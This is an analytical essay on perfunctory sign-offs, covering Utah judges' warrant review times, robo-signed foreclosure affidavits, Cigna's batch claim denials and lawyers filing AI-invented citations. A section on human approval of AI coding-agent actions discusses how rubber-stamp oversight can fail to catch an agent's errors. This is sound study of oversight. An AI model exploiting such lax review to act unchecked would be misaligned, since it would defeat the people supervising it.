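An officer chooses a template and fills in the suspected crime, the place to be searched, the officer's own experience and the facts that justify the search. The on-call judge then gets a text or an email, at any hour. Judge James Blanch told The Salt Lake Tribune (*New data show Utah judges are often spending less than three minutes*) that he changes his ringtone to something like an air-raid siren for his week on duty. He clicks a green thumb icon to approve or a red one to refuse. The on-call judge also handles arrest warrants, protective orders and early bail decisions that week.

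The recorded time runs from when the judge opens the application to when the judge decides, including any time away from the screen. The researchers therefore treat it as the maximum time the judge could have spent on the application.

| Outcome | Applications | Quickest tenth took at most | Median | Mean without the 17 longest reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 29,817 | 0:57 | 2:50 | 6:47 |
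| Refused | 2,195 | 2:33 | 6:54 | 20:51 |
| Withdrawn by the officer | 1,453 | 0:30 | 6:32 | 38:04 |
| All | 33,465 | 0:57 | 3:03 | 9:03 |

Judges took more than twice as long to refuse an application as to approve one. In principle, refusing should be quicker, because the judge can stop at the first missing requirement. The researchers infer that judges expect to approve and slow down only if something looks wrong. That is probably right, although a judge who refuses must also write the officer a reason, which adds to the time.

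### Whether three minutes is long enough

The median affidavit (the officer's sworn statement) has 979 words. The average adult reads non-fiction at about 238 words a minute, so would need just over four minutes to read it. Judges probably read legal documents faster, especially familiar ones. But even assuming speeds of up to 650 words a minute, the researchers found many approvals that were too quick for the judge to have read every word. They conclude that judges skimmed or only partly read at least half of the affidavits they approved.

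A judge can skip much of an affidavit and still review it properly. About half of the typical text is standard wording, the officer's qualifications and other material that says little about the case. The researchers used a language model to pick out the facts, which had a median length of 465 words. At an ordinary reading speed, those take just under two minutes, which leaves almost a minute of the median approval time to think. That is not long to decide whether police may enter someone's home, but it does not show that the typical judge failed to read the facts.

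The quickest approvals are much harder to defend. Judges approved 1,863 applications in a minute or less, not counting drink-driving cases and resubmissions. The median time was 43 seconds, but these affidavits were about as long as the others, with a median of 438 words of facts. Reading that much in that time requires about 610 words a minute, roughly the speed at which people can scan a page for a particular word. One judge took 46 seconds to approve a night-time no-knock search based on nearly 2,700 words of dense factual detail, which would mean reading about 3,500 words a minute. Unless the judge already knew the case, they approved the search without reading the affidavit in full.

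Judges did not seem to spend much more time on longer affidavits. The correlation between an affidavit's length and the time a judge took to approve it was 0.069, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It was 0.066 when the length included only the facts. De Figueiredo said in UConn Today's *UConn Study of Warrant Reviews Exposes Need for Reform* that this suggests judges "are only doing a perfunctory reading".

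The correlation between affidavit length and review time is weaker evidence than it looks, because interruptions can hide a real relationship. Suppose every judge reads 600 words a minute and affidavit length has a standard deviation of 900 words. Reading time then has a standard deviation of 1.5 minutes. If judges also take phone calls or go to lunch with the file open, and the length of these breaks has a standard deviation of 20 minutes, the correlation drops to about 0.07, even though every judge has read every word.

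When the researchers allowed for the type of warrant, the judge's background and the time of day, they found that each extra word added about a tenth of a second to the review time, or a minute for every 600 words. So judges seem to spend longer on longer affidavits, but at a pace closer to skimming than to careful reading.

### The judges' explanations

Judges have given several reasons for approving warrants quickly. Warrants for a suspected drunk driver's blood are short and formulaic, and the driver's blood alcohol level is falling while the judge reads. An officer may be resubmitting an application the judge has already read. Judge Todd Shaughnessy told The Salt Lake Tribune (2019) that officers working on one crime scene sometimes submit as many as 70 affidavits with only a sentence or two changed, and that he skips to the new part. An officer may also have discussed the case with the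 judge by phone beforehand.

The researchers tested most of these explanations by leaving the relevant approvals out.

| Approvals included | Median review time |
|---|---|
| All | 2:50 |
| Without drink-driving cases | 3:11 |
| First submissions only | 2:53 |
| Without affidavits that closely match another | 2:38 |

None of these changes the picture much, but the test for matching affidavits has a flaw. If an officer submits 70 similar affidavits, the judge should read the first one properly and can skim the other 69. The researchers dropped every affidavit in such batches, including the first, which should have taken longest to review. Keeping the first affidavit in each batch would have been a fairer test of what Shaughnessy described. His point about telephone calls cannot be tested with the logs.

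### Three minutes or twelve

The Utah judiciary disputes the study. In a statement quoted in KSL NewsRadio's *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions* (2026), it said it had pointed out inaccurate data and methodological problems almost a year before publication, and that the researchers had chosen not to make its suggested corrections. It also said its own data show that judges spend an average of about 12 minutes on each warrant. The quoted text does not include the years covered or how the courts calculated the average.

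Both figures could be correct. Suppose a judge reviews nine warrants in three minutes each, then opens a tenth, gets called into court and approves it 93 minutes after opening it. The median is 3 minutes, the length of a typical review, but the mean is 12. A few files left open for a long time can raise the mean this much.

A few very long reviews raise the mean in Utah's logs. One refused application was apparently open for 126 days, which adds more than five minutes to the mean for all 33,465 applications. The mean is 22 minutes and 45 seconds with every record included, and 9 minutes and 3 seconds without the 17 reviews that lasted more than 60 hours. The courts' figure of 12 minutes falls between the two, so the courts may have used similar data with a different cutoff. An earlier set of state data, covering the year from April 2017, was skewed in the same way. The average review took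 about eight minutes, but judges approved nearly 60% of warrants in less than three, according to The Salt Lake Tribune.

The judiciary may also be right that some of the data are wrong. Some judges reported that the software logged them out in the middle of a review. If the clock restarted when they logged back in, a long review would be recorded as a short one. The researchers looked for signs of this and found none, but they admit that a restarted clock would probably leave no trace in their copy of the data.

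The courts could easily settle much of this. They could publish the median review time from their own data for the same dates, the share of approvals that took less than a minute, and a list of the records they consider wrong. A technician could test whether the clock restarts after a lost connection by opening a dummy application, disconnecting after five minutes, logging back in and checking what the system records. Software that recorded when a judge scrolled or stopped using the page would help distinguish reading time from idle time.

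If the courts' median review time also turns out to be three minutes, their 12-minute average will be weak evidence of careful review, because judges who leave some files open during breaks raise the average without reading the other files more carefully.

### Fast judges and strict judges

About half of the judges had a median approval time of three minutes or less, 20 had a median of two minutes or less, and a few had medians of around one minute. Within a single district, the slowest judge sometimes took nine or ten times as long as the quickest. On-call duty rotates, so judges in the same district should see broadly similar applications over time. Some judges may be more efficient, but reading speed alone seems unlikely to explain a tenfold difference.

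Approval rates varied too, with some judges approving nearly every application and colleagues in the same district approving less than 80%. Most judges refuse at least 4 or 5%, so the study argues that a judge who refuses none is probably not taking the job seriously. Maximo Langer, who reviewed the study for Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss new scholarship, found this argument persuasive.

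How convincing this is depends on how many applications the judge has decided. The comparison includes judges with only a little over 30 decisions. If every judge refused 6% of applications, about one in six would still approve their first 30 by chance. Chance would be a very unlikely explanation for a judge approving 200 in a row.

The comparison also relies on some guesswork, because Utah's records name the judge who approved a warrant but not the one who refused it. De Figueiredo and colleagues worked out the on-call rota from the approvals and assigned each refusal to the judge on duty. They left out two of the eight districts because backup judges stepped in too often. In the other six, this method may assign a strict backup judge's refusals to a lenient colleague, which would make the two look more alike than they are.

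Officers' choice of judge may also hide some of the difference. Several officers told the researchers that they knew which judges to avoid and sometimes held an application until a more favourable judge came on duty. If they do this with their weaker applications, strict judges receive stronger applications than lenient judges do. A lenient judge with a 99% approval rate may therefore be approving more bad applications than the figure suggests.

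The judge's background seems to matter. After adjusting for district and time, the odds of approval were about 60% lower with a judge who had a law degree and about 30% lower with a former prosecutor. The researchers had expected former prosecutors to be more lenient. Judges with law degrees also took over five minutes longer on average, though the evidence for that is weaker. People who know what a bad application looks like may be more likely to notice one, which would explain these results. But only about 7% of the judges had no law degree, so a few unusual judges could account for much of the difference in approvals between those with and without one.

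### What the approved warrants contained

Court officials say critics are measuring the wrong thing. Michael Drechsel, a state court administrator, told The Salt Lake Tribune in 2019 that what matters is whether judges approve warrants they should refuse, and that the courts had seen no sign of it. He is right about the measure, but the courts are not well placed to notice such mistakes, because a bad warrant normally comes to light only if a defence lawyer challenges it after the search. Blanch had seen two such challenges in six years, and several other judges had never seen one. Steve Burton, a defence lawyer, said challenges were rarely worth the trouble because they mean asking one judge to rule that another was wrong. If police search a home and find nothing, there may never be a court case in which anyone could object.

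Reading the warrants is a better test. The researchers read the affidavits, warrants and lists of seized items for a random sample of 231 approvals. As they expected, most of the approvals were justified, but several had very weak grounds.

In one case, an officer who had found a stolen gun under a car seat asked for DNA from both people in the car. The affidavit gave no facts connecting the gun to a need for DNA. In another, the officer had good evidence that someone was using a particular internet connection to share child abuse images, but asked to search everyone living at the address. More often the faults were minor, such as a missing address or a sentence that was hard to follow. The judge had usually copied the officer's wording into the warrant.

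The researchers then read 40 of the applications that judges had approved in a minute or less. One judge took 39 seconds to approve a search application in which the officer, or the software, had put details in the wrong boxes. The resulting warrant allowed police to seize "a rose gold iPhone with a clear case and broken screen protector" without identifying its owner. The mistake probably did no harm, because the officer knew which phone to look for, but anyone who read the warrant before approving it should have seen the problem.

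The study does not report how many of the 231 warrants judges should have refused, which is needed to estimate the share of bad applications they caught. If 5 of the 231 were bad, about 650 of all the approved warrants were probably bad. Judges refused 2,195 applications, so if all those refusals were right, they caught about 77% of the bad applications. If 20 of the 231 were bad, they caught only about 46%. Either estimate would be rough. Nobody can check whether the refusals were right, because the state deletes refused applications within weeks or months. Finding 5 bad warrants in a sample of 231 is also consistent with a true rate between about 0.7% and 5%. Lawyers often disagree about what counts as probable cause, too.

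Some very quick approvals were probably correct. The Salt Lake Tribune described a case in which an officer had stopped three cars in three days as they left the same house, and found methamphetamine or heroin on every driver. The officer explained this in six pages, and the judge approved the search in 27 seconds. The grounds look strong, but a judge who skipped the six pages would have approved weak grounds just as quickly. Burton complains that such a judge gets the right answer "by coincidence", which is close to the definition of rubber-stamping.

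In 2019 Burton's association and Libertas, a libertarian think tank, wanted the state to make judges write down, copy or highlight the passage that showed probable cause. A judge who had read the affidavit could do this in a few seconds, and one who had not would at least have to look for a passage, although they could pick the first paragraph of facts every time. The researchers are sceptical of a compulsory waiting time, which would delay officers without making anyone read. They prefer random audits, in which a second judge would review an hour of a colleague's decisions as they came in. If the second judge decided before seeing the first judge's answer, the audit would be an independent check, and disagreements would show which applications deserved a closer look.

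### Two minutes and twelve seconds in 1980

Judges reviewed warrant applications quickly long before Utah introduced electronic warrants in 2008. Officers there generally had to travel to see a judge before the change, and approving a search now takes a click. *The Search Warrant Process* (Van Duizend, Sutton and Carter, 1984) covers an American city under the name River City. A researcher spent three and a half months there, and the team watched 84 officers present their applications in person. The median review took 2 minutes and 12 seconds. The magistrates refused seven of the 84 applications, or 8%, a rate similar to Utah's.

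The mean in River City was 2 minutes and 48 seconds, only slightly above the median. That small gap supports the view that Utah's much higher mean comes largely from files left open, because the River City observer timed only the conversation. The River City magistrates also knew they were being watched, so their ordinary reviews may have been even shorter.

Unlike a judge with a phone at 3 a.m., they had the officer in the room to answer questions, and many let officers add missing information on the spot. In all seven cities studied, a senior officer or a prosecutor usually looked at the application first. Prosecutors in one city estimated that they sent back between a third and a half of applications for more detail. If that is accurate, most of the real review happened before the judge saw the application, and a two-minute check of what remained may have been reasonable. In Utah, prosecutors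 commonly look first in some districts, but only some of the time in others.

The old procedure also made officers do more work. One detective complained that even an arrest warrant took half a day, and a search warrant two or three times as long. Few officers would have gone to that trouble for a hunch. Electronic applications take much less effort, and the number in Utah rose by about 16% a year during the study. Some of the new applications may be weaker ones that officers would once have dropped, though nobody has measured this. If so, judges now need to catch more errors than they did in 1980.

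In each of the seven cities, police found something worth seizing in at least 84% of the searches they reported on, though officers sometimes failed to file a report, probably when they had found nothing. Defence lawyers challenged the evidence in 139 of the 347 criminal cases that followed, and judges excluded it in 17. These results suggest that most applications were sound, but they provide little evidence about whether the magistrates' review contributed to that.

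Judges who found a flaw in a warrant did not always reject it. One recalled telling officers, "This is a bad warrant, so don't shoot nobody". He wanted them to take the drugs off the street and did not expect a prosecution. Review times and approval rates would not distinguish this approval from an ordinary one.

### When the preparer is a computer

Public bodies that use algorithms often publish, or let slip, how often their staff overrule them. The figures are usually low.

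From 2014, Polish job centres used a computer to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but did so in about 0.6% of cases, according to a 2015 report by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group. The government abandoned the system in 2019, after the constitutional court ruled against the way it was set up. In Catalonia, prison staff use a tool called RisCanvi to estimate whether a prisoner will reoffend. The newspaper La Vanguardia reported in 2021 that staff changed its rating in 3.2% of cases. Spanish police use a system called VioGén to judge how much danger a victim of domestic violence is in. Officials told The New York Times in 2024 that officers accepted its score about 95% of the time.

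AI agents now ask for approval far more often than any of these. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, normally asks its user before it edits files or runs commands that might do damage. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users approved 93% of these requests.

An override rate does set a limit on how good the review can have been. Signers cannot have caught more errors than the number of outputs they changed, so

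detection rate ≤ override rate ÷ error rate

The last column of the table shows the limit if one output in ten was wrong.

| System | Person who approves | Share changed or refused | Most errors that could have been caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish job centres | Clerk | 0.6% | 6% |
| RisCanvi | Prison staff | 3.2% | 32% |
| VioGén | Police officer | About 5% | 50% |
| Claude Code | User | 7% | 70% |

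The clerks missed nearly all of the errors if one Polish profile in ten was wrong, but they could have caught every one if only one in 200 was. The system's error rate is hard even to define, because nobody can say for certain which group a particular unemployed person belonged in.

Very short review times are clearer evidence of rubber-stamping. Doctors at the insurer Cigna, for example, reportedly spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each medical claim they denied. But measuring review time requires a log that records when the reviewer opened the case, as Utah's does. Most systems record only when the case arrived and when somebody approved it, so a file that waited an hour and was then reviewed for ten seconds appears to have been reviewed for an hour.

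A system's rules can also limit what its overseers can correct. According to a 2022 audit by Eticas, a Spanish organisation that examines algorithms, officers could raise a VioGén score but not lower it, so even a careful review could not correct a score that was too high. The rule may be sensible where the worst mistake is to leave someone in danger, but it makes the 5% hard to compare with rates elsewhere.

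Users often refuse an AI agent's proposed action for reasons unrelated to safety, such as wanting the work done differently. Approvals can also become less informative as people gain experience. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that new users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while those who had used it for around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Yet the experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to have stopped approving each step and started watching for problems. It is unclear whether they catch more problems this way, and they may step in too late to stop an action that cannot be undone.

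### People who overruled the machine

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who take calls about possible child abuse or neglect decide which families to investigate. A computer gives them a score based on the family's records. For a time, a software fault fed it wrong information, so some scores were wrong, and the staff did not know. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later worked out the correct scores and found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong than when it was right, even when overriding it required a supervisor's permission.

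The fault had the same effect as seeding errors to test the staff, except that the errors were genuine and the staff had no idea that anyone would study them. This makes it some of the best evidence that overseers can do real review in ordinary work. Unlike most of the signers in Poland or Utah, the staff had heard what the caller said and could look up the family's history, so they could form their own view of the case. They may never have noticed that a score was wrong, and may simply have given more weight to what they already knew.

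Bail judges overrule risk scores much more often. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, Stevenson (2018) studied Kentucky, which began requiring judges to consider these scores in 2011. If judges had followed the recommendations that came with the scores, they would have released about 90% of defendants without payment at the first decision, but they released 29%. Judges risk far more criticism for releasing someone who commits a crime than for detaining someone who would not have, so the overrides may reflect that risk as much as careful review.

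Frequent disagreement with an algorithm doesn't mean that the judge is right, either. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, examined bail decisions in a large American city. About 10% of judges did better than the algorithm when they overruled it. The other 90% did worse, and most judges did no better than if they had chosen which cases to overrule at random.

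## Court and enforcement cases about signing without reading

A lawsuit can sometimes reveal what a signer was thinking, because lawyers can question the signer under oath and demand the employer's emails, instructions and targets. A log can only show what the signer did, such as a judge approving a warrant in 40 seconds.

### Foreclosure affidavits

In about half of US states, a lender has to go to court to take a borrower's home. If the borrower raises no real dispute, the judge can decide the case from written evidence alone. The main evidence is then an affidavit in which an employee of the lender, or of the company that collects its payments, swears to what the borrower owes. The employee must swear from personal knowledge, which in practice means having looked at the loan records.

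When foreclosures multiplied after 2007, the big mortgage companies had small teams sign these affidavits in bulk. Jeffrey Stephan, who led one such team at GMAC Mortgage, signed up to 10,000 documents a month. Even if he did nothing else all day, he had about a minute for each. In sworn testimony in 2009 and 2010, he admitted that he signed affidavits without reading them through or checking that the exhibits were attached. The notaries who certified that he had sworn in front of them were not there when he signed. Newspapers called the practice robo-signing.

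Some of that testimony came out because Thomas Cox, a volunteer lawyer in Maine defending a woman who had fallen behind on her mortgage, thought that Stephan's affidavit looked odd. GMAC suspended evictions in 23 states in September 2010, and other large companies soon halted foreclosures. A Florida court had already sanctioned GMAC over similar affidavits in 2006, after which the company told its staff to verify what they signed.

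At DocX, a firm that prepared mortgage documents for lenders, employees signed one another's names to get through the work faster. Its former president, Lorraine Brown, pleaded guilty to a scheme involving more than a million documents and got five years in prison. Few other people faced charges.

In February 2012, the five largest mortgage companies agreed to a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states. Most of the money was relief for borrowers, and the settlement covered other abuses as well, so the total is a poor measure of the penalty for false affidavits. The settlement's new working rules are more relevant to sign-offs. They required signers to review the records themselves and barred companies from paying staff by volume in ways that encouraged haste. An independent monitor oversaw tests of samples of signed affidavits, and a company failed if more than 5%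 contained errors. The tests therefore measured the quality of the signed work, rather than only compliance with signing rules.

Most of the robo-signed affidavits were probably right that the borrower was behind on payments. Federal regulators examined about 2,800 foreclosure files in late 2010 and found that the borrowers were seriously behind, but also that a small number of the foreclosures should not have gone ahead, for instance because the borrower was in bankruptcy, was serving in the military or was already on a trial plan to reduce the payments. Someone who opened the file had a good chance of noticing those facts. Regulators then ordered a much larger review by outside consultants, but abandoned most of it in 2013 after the consultants had charged roughly $2 billion, far more than the signers' time cost.

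### Lawyers who sued in bulk

US law forbids debt collectors from falsely implying that a letter or lawsuit comes from a lawyer. Courts have read this to mean that a lawyer whose name is on the document must have been meaningfully involved in producing it. The rule goes back to *Clomon v. Jackson* (1993), in which a federal appeals court held that collection letters bearing a printed copy of a lawyer's signature were misleading. The lawyer had approved the wording but had not looked at the debtors' files.

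In 2014 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US regulator for consumer finance, sued Frederick J. Hanna & Associates, a Georgia law firm, alleging that its lawyers signed debt-collection suits with little review. The firm had filed more than 350,000 of these suits there in about five years. According to the bureau, support staff and software prepared the suits, and the firm expected its lawyers to spend less than a minute on each. One lawyer had signed over 130,000 suits in two years, or about 260 every working day. The firm argued that the bureau could not regulate the practice of law, but the judge let the case proceed. In December 2015 the firm agreed to pay $3.1 million and to review specified account documents before suing.

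In a private case, *Bock v. Pressler & Pressler* (2014), the firm's computer recorded that a lawyer had spent about four seconds on the complaint against Bock. He handled 673 complaints that day and approved 663 of them, or 98.5%. The trial judge ruled that four seconds was not enough, but an appeals court later sent the case back over whether Bock had suffered an injury that entitled him to sue. The lawyer's approval rate is almost identical to that of the careful signer in the 1,000-file example, who catches 80% of the flaws.

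The bureau did worse against Weltman, Weinberg & Reis, an Ohio firm, partly because it challenged the firm's demand letters rather than its lawsuits. After an advisory jury returned a mixed verdict at trial in 2018, Judge Donald Nugent ruled for the firm in *CFPB v. Weltman, Weinberg & Reis* (2018). He accepted that the firm did not require a lawyer to review each account before sending a letter, and that its lawyers formed no professional judgment about whether the debt was valid. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB loses FDCPA lawsuit against law firm* (2018) reports that he still found them "meaningfully and substantially involved".

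The legal question was whether the letters misled anyone. They truthfully said that they came from a law firm. They did not say that a lawyer had reviewed the account, and they did not mention legal action, according to RESPA News' *CFPB loses case against Cleveland debt collector*. The bureau also had not shown that the letterhead led anyone to pay a debt they did not owe. A lawyer who signs a lawsuit, by contrast, is telling the court that they have looked into the claim.

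Nobody has settled how much review is enough. National Mortgage News' *Legal industry scores victory over CFPB in debt collection battle* quotes Nugent as writing that there is no specific test for meaningful involvement. insideARM (2018), a trade publication, asked whether a meaningful review takes 30 seconds, five minutes or two hours. In 2019 the CFPB proposed to protect lawyers who personally reviewed the complaint and its supporting information and made their own decision to sue, but it left the protection out of the final rule.

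A minimum review time would be easy to enforce, but it would not guarantee that lawyers catch errors. Many of these suits rested on a spreadsheet row from the creditor, which a lawyer could study for an hour without discovering that the debtor had already paid. Most people sued over consumer debts never respond, so the creditor wins by default and nobody may ever discover the error. In the payoff model, that makes *q*, the chance that somebody traces an error to the signer, very small.

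### Cigna's batches of denials

Many states require an insurance company's doctor to review a claim before the company refuses it on medical grounds. California calls for a "thorough, fair and objective investigation". Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, used a system called PxDx (for "procedure-to-diagnosis") that checked each test or treatment against a list of the illnesses for which Cigna would cover it. If the patient's illness wasn't on the list, the system marked the claim for denial and a doctor signed the denial.

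ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported in 2023 that Cigna doctors signed claim denials in batches without opening the patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," a former Cigna doctor said. Company records showed more than 300,000 denials in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in January and February.

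The system would not have saved money if doctors had really reviewed each claim. Former executives said an ordinary denial, in which a nurse and then a doctor looked at the claim, could cost a few hundred dollars to process. Many of the tests cost about the same, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay for them without question. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list and estimated that it would refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or $135 a claim, which was less than the cost of having a doctor read each file.

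The review rule had once protected patients by making small denials too expensive to bother with, regardless of whether doctors caught errors. Batch signing removed that protection, though doctors still signed the denials.

Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal, so its doctors were unlikely to learn of most of their errors. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed after Cigna refused to pay for a $350 vitamin D test. Cigna had called the test unnecessary, although it confirmed that he had a deficiency. A second Cigna doctor reviewed his case and upheld the refusal, saying his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned the refusal seven months after the test.

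Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said that PxDx speeds up payment by automatically approving claims with the right diagnosis codes. It also said that nobody went without care, because patients had already had their tests. That last point is true of PxDx, but it does not address the charge that the doctors reviewed nothing.

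Other Cigna doctors did open files, but under time pressure. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes Debby Day, who reviewed requests that nurses had marked for denial or were unsure about. A monthly spreadsheet listed a "handle time" for each kind of decision: four minutes for approving a treatment in advance, two to five for most drugs, and four and a half for a hospital discharge. Day said these times were limits, while Cigna said they were averages of how long its doctors took.

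The spreadsheet also gave each doctor a score. Cigna would not explain it, but the reporters found a formula that exactly reproduced 87% of the scores:

score = (cases handled × minutes allotted per case) ÷ minutes worked

In 2020 Cigna told Day to raise her score to at least 70% or risk dismissal. A doctor who spent all day on four-minute cases could spend 5.7 minutes on each and still score 70%, so the target was less severe than the handle times suggest. But finding a mistake did not raise the score, and Day found several. One nurse had recommended refusing a neck scan when the patient had injured a hip. Another had entered a mother's name instead of her newborn's. When Day asked how often appeals overturned the doctors' decisions, nobody would tell her.

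Cigna called Day a "disgruntled former employee" and said it does not allow doctors to rubber-stamp a nurse's recommendation. It also argued that a doctor in a hurry would approve everything, since a denial takes more work. Another former Cigna doctor said denying was quicker, because the nurses had already written the wording for a denial. Which is quicker probably depends on what the nurse has prepared, and a company that wants careful review can make approving and denying equally quick.

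No court has yet decided after a trial whether PxDx broke the law. Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In March 2025 the judge dismissed their claims for denied benefits, with permission to try again, but let other parts of the case continue, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). After Cigna submitted sworn evidence from one of its doctors, he also accepted that three of the original plaintiffs could not sue over PxDx, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*.

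By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and both sides were still questioning witnesses for this case and a similar one in Connecticut. In a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), they proposed giving the patients until 29 October to ask for permission to sue on behalf of everyone affected, with the last arguments on that request due in March 2027. An earlier order had set the trial for November 2027. Meanwhile, several states have passed laws on insurers' use of AI.

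### Citations that AI invented

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing in a US federal court certifies that, to the best of their knowledge after a reasonable inquiry, its legal arguments have a basis in existing law. In an order quoted by Legal Dive, a judge took the signature to mean that the lawyers "themselves have read and analyzed all cited authorities".

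In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the first well-known case of its kind, lawyers suing an airline cited court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the court asked for copies, they produced excerpts that ChatGPT had also made up. The court fined them $5,000. It based its finding of bad faith partly on "conscious avoidance", meaning the lawyers had reason to suspect a problem and deliberately avoided confirming it. A rule like this weakens the incentive to sign without reading.

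Similar cases continued after the fine. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reports that the database held 712 decisions by December 2025, about 90% of them from that year. Vaquill (2026), a legal-technology company, found 2,184 on 12 October 2026, including 1,492 from the United States.

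Of the 50 most recent entries in early May 2026, 28 involved people representing themselves and 18 involved lawyers, not counting a prosecutor. More lawyers use AI, and judges and opponents now know to look for invented cases, so the rise in entries does not show that lawyers have become more careless.

Fines have mostly been small. Rodriguez (2026), in *Harboring No Hallucinations*, reviewed federal cases and found Rule 11 fines on individual lawyers of between $250 and $7,500. Suppose a brief cites 30 cases and looking up each one takes a minute of the lawyer's time, worth $5, so the full check costs $150. If the lawyer thinks one brief in 100 contains an invented case and expects a $7,500 fine for each such brief, checking saves an average of $75 per brief. The fine alone is then too small to justify the check, though lawyers also risk their reputation and clients, so the real incentive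 is stronger.

Orders to pay the other side's legal costs can be much larger. Rodriguez describes awards of $23,495.90 and $85,567.75 in two cases. If the second figure replaced the fine, checking the same brief would save $856. LawSites' *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) reports that in 2026 a federal appeals court fined two Tennessee lawyers $15,000 each and made them pay their opponents' fees, though the court did not expressly find that they had used AI.

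Rule 11 also normally gives lawyers 21 days to withdraw a filing without penalty after an opponent asks for sanctions. Rodriguez wants to remove this protection for invented citations. He has a point, since a lawyer who can withdraw a bad brief after someone else finds the error has less reason to look for it first. But withdrawing quickly saves the court time, and a lawyer who expects a penalty either way may be slower to admit the error.

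Courts have generally held the signer responsible even when a colleague introduced the errors. In an Alabama case, one lawyer added invented citations to motions that another signed. The signer did not know that anyone had used AI, but the judge held him at fault because checking would have taken little effort, according to Daily Journal's *Alabama case shows how AI shortcuts can be a fast track*. A Delaware judge was more lenient, fining only two of the three lawyers who had broken the rules, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The third, the local lawyer on the case, had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility anyway.

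A second signature does not guarantee that errors are caught either. The Eastern District of Pennsylvania (2026) found eight bad citations in a motion that two lawyers had signed. Judges can make the same mistake. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, a Georgia divorce case that Rodriguez describes, the trial judge was supposed to catch the lawyer's errors but issued an order, drafted by the husband's lawyer, that relied on cases that did not exist.

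### Extra certificates about AI

Some courts have responded by asking lawyers for another signature, either to disclose any use of AI or to certify that a person has checked its output. One version, quoted by Yeary (2026), makes lawyers promise to check any AI-drafted language against "print reporters or traditional legal databases". A Florida rule adopted in 2026 requires filers to certify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited", according to the National Law Review.

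The clearest evidence on compliance comes from Canada's Federal Court, which has required a signed declaration since December 2023 whenever a filing contains AI-generated content. Schmitz (2024), in *Fed. Ct. judges take to YouTube to address bar's & litigants' non-disclosure*, reports that the court had received two declarations by November 2024. It expected 24,000 cases that year. If 1% of those cases had involved AI-generated content, the court should have received about 240 declarations.

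The judges posted videos explaining the rule and promised not to hold a declaration against anyone. By May 2025 the court had still received only four or five declarations, according to the Canadian Bar Association's *Federal Courts Bench and Bar Committee Meeting Minutes* (2025), although more than half the people at a recent immigration-law meeting had said they used AI. That June the court made its first personal costs order for failing to declare AI use, requiring an immigration lawyer who had cited two invented cases to pay $100. In Schmitz (2025), *CJ Crampton says Federal Court 'won't hesitate' to impose costs on lawyers*, the departing chief justice called the low numbers "disconcerting" and threatened larger orders.

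Under the Canadian rule, lawyers must make a disclosure that invites scrutiny. The chief justice said one purpose was to let opponents pay more attention to the citations. A lawyer who keeps quiet avoids that attention, and the court finds out only if the citations turn out to be false. The fact that lawyers ignored this disclosure rule therefore doesn't show whether they would check more cases if they had to certify that they had checked each one. The oath experiments give some reason to hope they would, since the most effective oath named the exact act that people might lie about.

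In the United States, National Law Review's *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations, And What Could* (2026) argues that certificates fail because they add nothing to Rule 11, and a lawyer willing to violate that rule will also sign a false certificate. This is plausible, but the article's evidence is that invented citations keep appearing nationwide. That would happen even if certificates worked well in the minority of courtrooms that require them.

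Federal courts usually assign cases to judges at random, and judges in the same courthouse often have different rules about AI. A better test would be to run the same citation checker over filings sent to judges who require a certificate and filings sent to judges who don't. Nobody seems to have made this comparison. Counting sanctions would not be good enough, because judges who require certificates probably also look harder for invented cases.

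The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi considered requiring a certificate but decided against it after many commenters said existing rules were enough. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, Chief Judge Elrod (2026) later addressed a brief containing 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements. The brief's only signer blamed public legal databases and admitted using AI only when the court asked her directly. The court fined her $2,500 and wrote that the problem was "getting worse—not better". A certificate might not have helped, because the court did not believe much of what she told it afterwards and another signed statement would probably have been no more reliable.

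The *National Law Review* article proposes making lawyers attach a copy of every case they cite, so that the filing software can reject a brief with a missing case. This would stop most wholly invented cases without relying on anyone's honesty. It would not have stopped the brief in *Fletcher*, which attributed false quotations to real decisions, a form of the problem that Elrod says is now common. The software could search each attached case for the quoted words, but a lawyer would still have to read the case to know whether it supported the argument.

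### Volume, targets and missing files

In the foreclosure, debt and insurance cases, employers arranged the work so that real review was close to impossible. One person signed hundreds or thousands of items a week without the loan file, account records or medical notes at hand. Where managers tracked output, they counted finished items, and nobody counted errors. The people with the most reason to complain were often the least able to, because they were in debt, had no lawyer or were disputing only a few hundred dollars. Penalizing individual signers would have changed little unless it also changed what employers measured.

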